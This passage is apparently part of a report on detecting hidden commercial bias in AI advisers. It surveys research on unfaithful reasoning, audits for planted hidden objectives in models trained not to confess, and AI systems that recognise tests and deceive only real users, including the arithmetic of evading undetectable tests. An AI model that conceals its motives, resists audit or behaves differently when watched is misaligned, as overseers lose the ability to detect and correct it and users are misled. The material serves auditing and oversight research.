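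Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 open-weight models acknowledge in their written reasoning that a hint influenced their answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and then again with various hints towards a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

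The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases, and in between 39.7% and 89.9% for individual models. It depended on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Influenced cases that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

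Models were least likely to disclose social pressure, the kind of influence closest to flattery. The figures depend on the scoring method, though: a second method, which counted certain keywords as an acknowledgement, gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3% for the expert hint. Much of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor without acknowledging that his opinion had decided the answer. A user who reads "the professor favours C, and the calculation also gives C" may not realise that the professor's opinion made the difference.

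Most users read only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and their final answers about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may leave it out because a short answer usually explains the solution and not how the model reached it.

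An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young set out to extend, found lower rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the higher figure to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If that holds for commercial training, a model rewarded for sales could learn to promote a product without writing down why.

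All of these hints were artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found reasoning that misrepresented how models reached their answers even on ordinary test questions. This was less common in models trained to reason at length, but it still occurred.

### Why pressing for a confession can backfire

To learn more, a user might insist that the adviser list everything that influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested a similar instruction in 9,154 trials on 11 models. When the researchers explicitly told models to identify and report hints, the models frequently reported hints that weren't there (a false positive rate of 68.2%). The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models 23.7 points more likely to follow a hint.

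An adviser's confession to being paid means little if unpaid advisers often confess too. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that an adviser is paid. If every paid adviser confessed under pressure, but so did 68.2% of unpaid ones, a confession would raise that estimate only to 39%. A denial would show that the adviser was unpaid, but only under the generous assumption that every paid adviser confesses.

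False confessions are a particular risk with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user. A user who says "Admit it, someone is paying you" is telling it which answer she expects. The answer to a neutral question is better evidence, and an unprompted disclosure is better still if it names a sponsor and the user can check it.

### How much weight self-reports deserve

There is more reason to take self-reports seriously now than when conversation was the only evidence. Models can sometimes detect changes to their own activations, their written reasoning often includes what influenced it, and training models to confess can also lead them to admit objectives that the training didn't cover. Self-reports therefore provide real information, especially when an adviser admits something its operator would rather hide.

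The case against trusting an AI system's account of its own motives is that the user can't see what produced it. A model that checks its instructions and finds no sponsor can give the same answer as one told to deny having a sponsor. Better training makes self-reports more honest on average, but the operators with the most to hide have the most reason to choose or train models that will deny it. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to build disclosure into the model so that operators can't remove it. The models they tested fell far short of this.

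Both arguments can be right because they apply to different people. A developer can plant a motive, measure how often the model reports it, and train the model to report it more often. A user who has only one conversation and no way to check the answers should treat a specific admission as a reason to look further, but give a denial little weight.

### Questions with answers that can be checked

She can learn more by asking what would change the recommendation than by asking about the motive behind it. Suppose the adviser has recommended policy A, and that recommendation alone raises from 30% to 46% the chance that the adviser is being paid. She asks what would make B the better choice, and it answers that it would recommend B if A's excess on flood claims were above $500. This answer is also a self-report, but she can test it by opening a new conversation and giving the same details, except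 that A's flood excess is now $900.

Suppose an unpaid adviser would switch to B 90% of the time when the condition it stated for switching is met, while a paid one always recommends A. If the adviser still recommends A, the chance that it is paid rises to 90%. If it switches to B, it can't be a paid adviser of this kind. Even if paid advisers switched a fifth of the time to avoid suspicion, a switch would lower the chance to 16%. If the adviser instead denied being paid at the same point, the chance would fall only to 34%, and only if 40% of paid advisers admit to being paid.

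An unpaid adviser might fail to follow its stated conditions because it is bad at predicting its own behavior. If unpaid advisers followed them only 60% of the time, an adviser's sticking with A would raise the probability that it is paid to 68% instead of 90%. Either way, the user learns that the reason the adviser gave did not decide its advice. A paid adviser could also avoid detection by naming a condition that will never arise, such as B being free. The user should be suspicious of that answer too, since some realistic difference between two similar policies ought to be enough to change the recommendation.

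Other useful questions ask for facts that she can look up:

- What does each option cost, including fees and excesses?
- Which options did you leave out, and why?
- What is the strongest reason against the one you recommend?

Models seem to disclose facts like these more often. In Wu and colleagues' study, models that mentioned a sponsored flight omitted its price 21% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the sponsorship. Several newer models almost never omitted the price. A missing price is also easy to notice, unlike a missing sponsorship disclosure. The neutral table that worked so well in Maier and colleagues' trials had the same advantage, because it showed customers the cheaper flight without requiring the model to disclose anything about its instructions.

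Asking the adviser to promise loyalty is less useful. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still recommended the sponsored flight, often more than 90% of the time. Asking the adviser how confident it is doesn't help much either, unless the user has a record of how often it has been right when it claimed to be that sure.

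## What audits and company commitments can establish

A customer choosing between two insurance policies can question and test her chatbot, but she can't read its instructions or find out who pays the company behind it. An outside auditor could check both if the company gave them access. Few users will hire an auditor, and they are more likely to read a summary of an audit that someone else ordered or a company's promise about its own conduct.

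### What an auditor could inspect

An auditor could look for hidden incentives in five places:

- The operator's instructions show whether anyone told the model to favour a product. Anyone who could read them would have seen the nudge towards sponsors in the airline trials that Maier and colleagues repeated.
- Contracts show who pays the operator and for what.
- Training data, together with the rules for scoring answers, shows what the developer rewarded, though not always what the model learned from it.
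- The model's activations may contain signs of a goal that it doesn't mention.
- Logs show what the adviser told real customers. Even if it steers only one conversation in 200, a log of 10,000 would contain about 50 examples. An auditor could also check whether recommendations of policy A rose when a sponsorship deal began.

An audit needs to cover both the model and the contracts, because examining the model alone would miss a payment that the operator never mentioned to it, and the contracts would not show a habit of flattery that the model picked up in training.

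### Finding an objective that researchers planted

Researchers can test auditors by giving a model a hidden objective and asking the auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. Finally, they trained it to conceal what it was doing.

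Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same kind. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data. They searched the data, analysed activations and provoked the model into revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an ordinary user does, and it failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but in another auditing game cited in *AuditBench*, auditors who could only converse with models also failed to identify the ones that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

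Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate 56 models. Each was a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then trained the models not to confess. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

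| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have it continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Also have it write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also write the opening words of many of its replies | 51.6% |
| Also alter its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful setups used a second model to write many prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

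Tools that read or altered activations helped the agent a little on the models that were easiest to audit, raising its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Altering activations for honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. The three well-equipped human teams succeeded, but they could also search the training data, which the agent could not.

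By chatting with the models, the agent easily found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely found one that depended on a cue, in which some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had these models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and it then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on models with the weaker training against confession. The same method might expose an adviser that pushes policy A only on customers who have just inherited money, but commercial chatbots don't usually let their users try it.

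### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that her adviser has a hidden bias. Auditors who would find such a bias 58% of the time, and who never raise a false alarm, report that they found nothing. The chance of a bias is now:

0.30 × 0.42 / (0.30 × 0.42 + 0.70) ≈ 15%

The agent's average success rate on the hardest group of models was 22.2%. At that rate, an audit that found no bias would lower a 30% estimated chance of bias to 25%.

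The assumption about false alarms is optimistic. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show what the agent would have reported about a harmless model. An agent that makes ten guesses and gets one right has also made nine wrong accusations, and a real auditor would not be told which guess was right.

Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can read, whereas a goal that emerged during general training might be more diffuse. But planted objectives may also be harder to find, because the researchers trained their models to resist questioning. Before that training, many of the models readily admitted their objectives. A model that learned to flatter from users' ratings has not been trained to hide it.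 The benchmark therefore probably makes common habits such as flattery look harder to detect than they are, and unforeseen goals look easier. A more capable investigator than Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might also do better.

### When a model can recognise a test

An audit that relies on test questions is informative only if the adviser behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models distinguished tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people did. A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour.

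*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes the worst case, in which an AI system plans ahead, can tell tests from real use and cares only about what happens in real use. Such a system's behaviour in tests is not evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Good performance would still show that it has certain abilities, since it can't fake an ability it lacks.

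Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study what happens if the system can't tell the difference. They imagine a developer who can erase the system's memory and put it through simulations that look exactly like the real task. In a simple version of this, a system that wants to mislead a customer faces nine tests and then one real customer. The developer withdraws it if it misleads anyone in a test. Since all ten conversations look alike to the system, it can only choose a probability p of misleading in each. To mislead the real customer, it must first pass all nine tests, so the probability that it succeeds is:

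(1 − p)⁹ × p

Suppose an AI adviser misleads people with probability p in each conversation, and nine of its conversations are tests that it can't recognise. The chance that it passes all nine and then misleads the customer is highest when p is 0.1, and even then it is only about 4%. A system that recognised the tests could behave perfectly in all nine and then mislead the customer every time. When it can't recognise them, the risk of getting caught makes it honest in nine conversations out of ten, and the tests still catch it 61% of the time.

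*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that safety testing in simulated environments depends on the system being unable to tell a test from the real world. This condition is fragile because a system can get around it by recognising only some real conversations as real. If half of all customers have a long history with the service and no test account does, the system can pass every test and still mislead those customers.

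Few of the biases found in AI advisers so far seem to involve a model deliberately hiding them from auditors. A model that habitually flatters customers would probably flatter an auditor too, and comparison tests have exposed many biases even when the tests weren't disguised. But a company could also hide a bias by giving an auditor's account less biased instructions than its customers' accounts get. Logs of past conversations guard better against both kinds of deception, provided the auditor picks the sample and the company can't alter it. However, inspecting the logs means that a person or software reads what customers told the adviser in private.

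### When a promise counts as evidence

By itself, a company's promise that advertisers don't influence its chatbot is weak evidence, because a company that intended to break the promise could make it just as easily. The promise is stronger evidence if the company would lose something by breaking it. Suppose that selling influence over answers would earn a company $200 million, and that exposure would cost it $2 billion in lost customers and penalties. Breaking the promise is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 10%. An audit that raised this chance from 5% to 20% would therefore make it more profitable to keep the promise.

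For the insurance customer, such a promise works like an adviser's denial that it is paid. If the risk of exposure kept half of the paid operators from making the promise, seeing it would lower the customer's estimate of the chance of payment from 30% to 18%.

### OpenAI's rules for adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), then began showing adverts to some American adults on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the adverts appear on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, but not on the more expensive plans. By the end of August, they had reached more than 40 countries and were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

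| OpenAI's promise | What an outsider can check | What might follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts carry labels and stay separate from answers | Nearly all of it, since the screen shows it | Quick exposure and action for deceptive advertising |
| Adverts do not influence answers | Large effects, by comparing many answers | Lost users and legal action, if anyone could prove it |
| No adverts near sensitive topics | Much of it, by sending test questions | Bad publicity |
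| Advertisers do not see conversations | Little, without logs and contracts | Penalties under privacy law |
| No optimising for time spent in ChatGPT | Little, without training records and internal targets | Probably not much, because a breach would be hard to show |

The promise that matters most for advice is about what can influence the answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not accept payment to influence an answer, as The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reported. Nobody had independently verified the company's claims when Hindustan Times (2026) examined them in January in *Last resort to reality*.

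The market research company Comscore found adverts in 47% of the ChatGPT conversations about video games that it tracked in June, up from 3% in March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026). These figures come from volunteers using computers in the United States, and Comscore did not publish the number of conversations. The figures don't show whether the answers beside the adverts have changed. A researcher could compare answers on the free plan with those on a plan without adverts, but the plans may use different models, which could also explain any difference.

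OpenAI selects adverts with a system that runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). An auditor with access to the software could confirm this, and should also check whether the answering model ever reads the adverts, because reading them was enough to sway the models in the drug study that Shryock describes. OpenAI has said that users might soon be able to ask questions about an advert they have seen. If the advert's text then stays in the conversation, it could affect later answers.

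Separate software also doesn't remove every commercial incentive. OpenAI announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that advertisers could pay by the click, an option available since May. OpenAI says that by August most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on results such as sales. The company therefore earns more when conversations lead people to shop, even if no advertiser pays for a particular answer. A promise not to sell answers doesn't rule out training that gradually favours such conversations. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains its models this way, but only someone able to inspect what the training rewards could rule it out.

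A company can also loosen a rule without breaking it. OpenAI's February announcement excluded adverts near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped blocking adverts by default where people seek medical, legal or financial advice, though it still excludes conversations about personal health. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the announcement kept its original wording even after an update in August. In July, the analytics company SE Ranking found adverts on 28.69% of the commercial health questions it sent. Those were shopping questions, so the figure doesn't show a breach. But a user who relied on the announcement would have expected stricter rules than those in force.

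OpenAI is also testing new advert formats. Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that one format shows adverts while ChatGPT is working on a reply. Another, "Sponsored Agents", lets people who click an advert start a conversation sponsored by the business.

It is uncertain how much breaking a promise would harm OpenAI. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults, in which 63% agreed that adverts would make them trust AI search results less. After several weeks of showing real adverts, OpenAI reported no effect on its own measures of trust. People may object to adverts more in a survey than in use, and secret influence would not harm the company until somebody discovered it.

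### What rival companies promise

Anthropic makes a broader commitment in *Claude is a space to think*, promising that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers won't influence Claude's responses or place products in them. Anyone can check for sponsored links, but hidden influence would be as hard to detect in Claude as in ChatGPT. Anthropic's accounts would be easier to audit, though, because any payment from an advertiser for placement in Claude would break the promise.

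Anthropic argues that even adverts kept separate from Claude's answers would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude. Its income comes from subscriptions and business contracts, so it has no advertisers to please, but it still has its own products to sell. The pledge doesn't cover favouritism towards Anthropic, which Betley and colleagues and Finke and Casper both found in Claude models. It also can't guarantee how other companies that build services on Claude will behave. When Wu and colleagues wrote the operator's instructions, Claude sometimes favoured the sponsor.

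Breaking its promise to keep adverts out of its chatbot would embarrass Anthropic, which mocked chatbot adverts during the Super Bowl, as The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* recounts. Ending the promise openly would be less embarrassing, and Anthropic says it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision. Such positions can change quickly. In 2024 Altman called adverts "a last resort" for OpenAI, and less than two years later the company announced them.

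Other companies promise less. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares official policies as of May 2026. Google puts adverts in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, by default. Microsoft runs them in its Copilot assistant and says it keeps them separate from the assistant's response. Outsiders can check the placement and labels in both, but not whether commercial interests affect the text. Google has repeatedly denied wanting adverts in its Gemini chatbot, but a denial of present plans does little to stop it from adding them later. Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise adverts across its other apps, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), so a conversation with its AI can earn money even if no advert appears in it.

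### What the law requires

The laws that come closest to covering the incentives behind AI advice are consumer protection laws that predate chatbots. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies to pass off paid promotion as editorial content. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, including adverts that look like independent content, and against companies that break public promises to consumers. An operator that secretly took money to recommend policy A would probably break both sets of rules. But neither requires a company to explain what its training rewarded, and disclosing sponsors wouldn't reveal that a model flatters its users, because no sponsor is involved.

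Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a system that uses such techniques to talk someone into an insurance policy that leaves her uninsured after a flood, but it is unlikely to cover one that talks her into buying one novel instead of another. The United States has no equivalent federal ban for AI systems and relies mainly on its general law against unfair and deceptive practices.

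The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The audits cover duties such as keeping a public archive of adverts, but they apply to a chatbot only if regulators designate it as a very large platform or search engine. No US federal statute requires independent audits of AI advisers.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers developers of the most advanced models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. Comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits (Cooley, 2026).

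According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the Illinois auditors must assess whether a developer follows its published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The developer must publish a summary. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the framework as covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, and doesn't mention commercial bias in everyday advice.

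California has focused on the auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, and Senate Bill 813, which sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, CIO Dive reported. The register's rules bar auditing firms from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing, and a firm can lose its registration for a violation, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's (2025) analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for. The register could therefore make an audit of commercial influence more trustworthy, but another law or a willing company would have to order one.

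A developer could pass its Illinois audit, conducted by a registered California auditor, even if its chatbot recommended policy A to every customer who asked.

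## Getting a second opinion and asking for reasons that can be checked

A user who can't rely on an audit can still ask another adviser. She learns less from the second recommendation if the things that could make the first one wrong would also affect the second.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the user has no idea of the answer beforehand. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. So when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68).

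If the second adviser copies the first one's answer half the time, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 12% of the time. So when they agree, they are right only 86% of the time. If one seller pays both advisers to say yes, they agree whatever the truth is, and the user learns nothing from their agreement.

She usually doesn't know which of these cases she is in. In the insurance example, there was a 30% chance that A's seller was paying the adviser, and hearing one adviser recommend A made her 72% confident in A. The table shows what a second adviser adds if the seller decides independently whether to pay each one, and if it pays both or neither.

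| What she hears | Payments independent | Both paid or neither |
|---|---|---|
| "A" from both | 86% for A | 74% for A |
| "A" from one, "B" from the other | 78% for B | 50% for each |

If the seller pays both or neither, a second "A" adds only two points. A "B" from either adviser proves that neither is paid, but she then has two equally reliable advisers who disagree.

Users can also create the copying problem themselves. Someone who pastes one chatbot's recommendation into another and asks whether it is right invites the second to agree. She should instead ask the second chatbot the original question in a new conversation, without mentioning the first one's recommendation.

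### How often language models make the same mistakes

Chatbots make many of the same mistakes even when they never see each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

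This measures only whether models choose the same wrong answer, but they may also tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two chatbots each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, an answer they agreed on would be wrong 2% of the time. If the second chatbot missed half the questions the first missed, and they chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both missed, an answer they agreed on would be wrong 8% of the time.

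Choosing a chatbot from another company only modestly reduces the risk of shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points, after allowing for other differences. Accuracy had a larger effect in the set of 71 models, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often. The most accurate chatbots, which users would most want to compare, are therefore the most likely to share mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model from Google's Gemma family and a larger one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

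Some of this agreement arises because almost every model tends to give certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this and still found shared errors among 38 models. To predict which pairs would share the fewest, they compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing. Choosing two very different models instead of two similar ones may therefore roughly halve their agreement on errors, but a user can't identify such a pair just by noticing that the models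 express different ideas.

With numerical estimates, one can calculate how many independent opinions a group of advisers is worth. If n advisers are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate at r, their average is as good as that of this many independent advisers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, so asking all three is worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.2, asking three people would be worth 2.1 independent forecasts. For rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models, which makes 30 estimates worth 1.65 independent ones. Repeated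 estimates from the same model correlated at 0.91, so asking one model 30 times would be worth 1.1.

A majority vote among several AI models isn't reliably more accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, a vote among the three best models scored 90.0%, the same as the best one alone, and a vote among five or seven scored 91.1%. A user who doesn't know which model is best may still do better with a vote than by picking one at random.

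All of these studies measured honest mistakes. A second chatbot probably protects better against a sponsor's influence than against such mistakes, because a seller who pays one service may not have paid the other. A rival company also has no obvious reason to make its chatbot favour the first chatbot's developer. But if both chatbots were trained on users' approval, both may flatter the user, and they may well agree with each other because each agrees with her. She can reduce this risk by keeping her own opinion out of the question.

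### Advisers who want opposite things

Consulting two biased advisers can help if they are biased in opposite directions. Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), extended Crawford and Sobel's theory to someone who consults two advisers in turn, where the second hears the first's advice. If both want a customer to buy too much insurance, she does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. The second adviser has no reason to expose an exaggeration that suits him too. If one wants her to buy too much and the other too little, consulting both always helps. She still can't learn everything from one round of advice, but she may be able to if the advisers can rebut each other.

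A small example shows where the gain comes from. As before, the right amount of cover ω can be anything from 0 to 1. One adviser wants the customer to buy 0.12 more than she needs, and the other wants her to buy 0.12 less. She asks them separately. In one stable outcome, the first says "low" only when ω is below some boundary t, the second says "high" only when ω is above 1 − t, and she buys the middle of the interval that remains. At the boundary, the first adviser must be indifferent between her buying t/2 and 0.50:

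t + 0.12 = (t/2 + 0.50) / 2

This gives t = 0.17, so she buys 0.09, 0.50 or 0.91. Her average loss is 0.024, compared with 0.035 when she consults only the first adviser. Each adviser's warning goes against his own interest, so she can believe both.

Asking separately can, in principle, help even when both advisers want her to buy too much. Suppose she always buys the lower of the two amounts they recommend. If one adviser is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating. But if both add 0.12, both get what they want, and neither has a reason to stop. Battaglini (1999), in an early version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that honest outcomes of this sort can't be sustained if there is even a tiny chance that an adviser has the facts wrong.

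### Dividing a question between two advisers

A user with two biased advisers has a better chance of learning the truth when the question has more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002) proved that the user can often learn the whole truth in such cases.

Suppose a customer needs 0.5 units of flood cover and 0.3 of theft cover. Adviser X wants her to buy 0.1 too much of each. Adviser Y wants her to buy 0.1 too much flood cover and 0.1 too little theft cover. X has no reason to misstate the difference between the two amounts, so she asks X for it and gets 0.2. Y has no reason to misstate the total, so she asks Y for that and gets 0.8. She can then work out both amounts.

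X would like her to spend more, but Y's answer has already fixed the total. X can influence only how she divides it, and he wants the same division she does, so he has no reason to mislead her. Y is honest for the same reason. This works however large the biases are, as long as they don't point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions.

The customer has to know which way each adviser leans, though, and that is hard to know when incentives are hidden. Suppose X secretly earns commission only on flood cover and wants her to buy 0.2 too much of it. He will now report a difference of 0.4, and she will buy 0.6 of flood cover and 0.2 of theft cover, with no sign that anything is wrong. The advisers also have to know the right amounts and must not coordinate their answers, which chatbots that share a sponsor could do.

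Even people who know the biases find the calculation hard. In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) had participants look for one correct point among 129,600, with advice from two people whose biases they knew. When each adviser was unbiased on one of the two issues, just under a quarter of choices were exactly right and many others were close. Participants lost this accuracy when they had to combine the answers across issues, as in the flood and theft example. The advisers still exaggerated in predictable ways, but participants treated each issue separately and ignored what they could learn about one from the advice on the other.

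Users can ask each adviser only about matters in which it has no obvious stake. For example, an insurer's chatbot is a poor guide to whether to buy from that insurer, but it may be good for finding out which of the insurer's similarly priced policies covers a flooded basement.

### Using an AI system to screen advice

A user could show a second chatbot the first adviser's recommendation and ask how much to trust it, instead of asking the chatbot for its own. The chatbot would then have to assess the adviser's incentives for her.

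Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested language models on Oktar and colleagues' stories about recommended credit cards, houses and medicines. They checked whether the models' product ratings followed from their ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and the bonus, as Oktar and colleagues' theory predicts. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.33 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

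The models did much worse on 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with product names removed. Across three models and four ways of asking, the correlation never exceeded 0.19. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to at most 0.31. Results were worse for longer sales pitches. The low correlation doesn't prove that the models were gullible. They may have used details in the pitch that the theory leaves out, and nobody measured how good the products were. The models are also old now.

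Newer models can still fall for bad advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on finding a safe download, choosing the best deal among online listings and picking a secure software fix. A GPT-5 adviser had the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead them. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by an average of 40.6 percentage points.

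The models could tell good advice from bad when the researchers asked them to. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious adviser's recommended actions at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54. They evidently could judge the advice but often didn't do so before acting.

Robinson and colleagues built a procedure that has a model evaluate advice before following it. In separate queries, the model identifies the action the adviser recommends, judges how good that action is without seeing the adviser's arguments, and chooses an action without any advice. A formula then raises or lowers a score for the adviser, and the system follows the advice only if this score exceeds an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. Under malicious advice, the procedure improved success by 36.4 points, compared with 18.1 points from simply warning the models that the advice might be manipulative.

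Both remedies lowered success when the adviser was helpful, the procedure by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6. The formula helps explain why. An adviser starts with a score of 0.5, and one recommendation that the model values at 0.54 raises it only to 0.57. A model that succeeds 70% of the time by itself will therefore ignore that advice, even though it is good. The study is also small, with four download tasks and ten of each other type.

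A user can give a second chatbot the facts about both policies without the first adviser's arguments, ask it to choose, and only then compare its choice with the first adviser's recommendation. If she pastes in the whole sales pitch, the pitch may sway the second chatbot.

### When the adviser expects her to ask a chatbot

A human adviser may adjust his advice if he knows that clients check it with AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what the client's chatbot will say because he can ask it himself. He shifts his recommendation in the opposite direction to cancel the chatbot's influence.

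Suppose he wants a client to buy $260,000 of cover, and he knows that her chatbot will recommend $200,000. If she consults it, she will average the two recommendations, and otherwise she will do what he says. The best recommendation for him depends on how often she consults the chatbot:

| She consults the chatbot | He recommends | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| Two-thirds of the time | $280,000 | $240,000 with the chatbot, $280,000 without |
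| Always | $320,000 | $260,000 |

The adviser gets exactly what he wants if the client never asks a chatbot or always does. He does worst when the client asks only some of the time, two-thirds in this example, because a single recommendation can't suit both the case where the client asks and the case where the client doesn't.

Always getting a second opinion therefore doesn't protect the client here. This result depends on her averaging the two answers without suspecting that he has exaggerated, and on his knowing what the chatbot will say and how much she trusts it. She can make the chatbot's answer harder to predict by giving it details he doesn't have. Better still, she can ask him why she needs $320,000 and check his reasons.

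### Why checkable claims can force advisers to disclose

An adviser can exaggerate freely only when users can't verify the claims. If they can, they may also infer from an adviser's silence that it is withholding unfavorable information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981.

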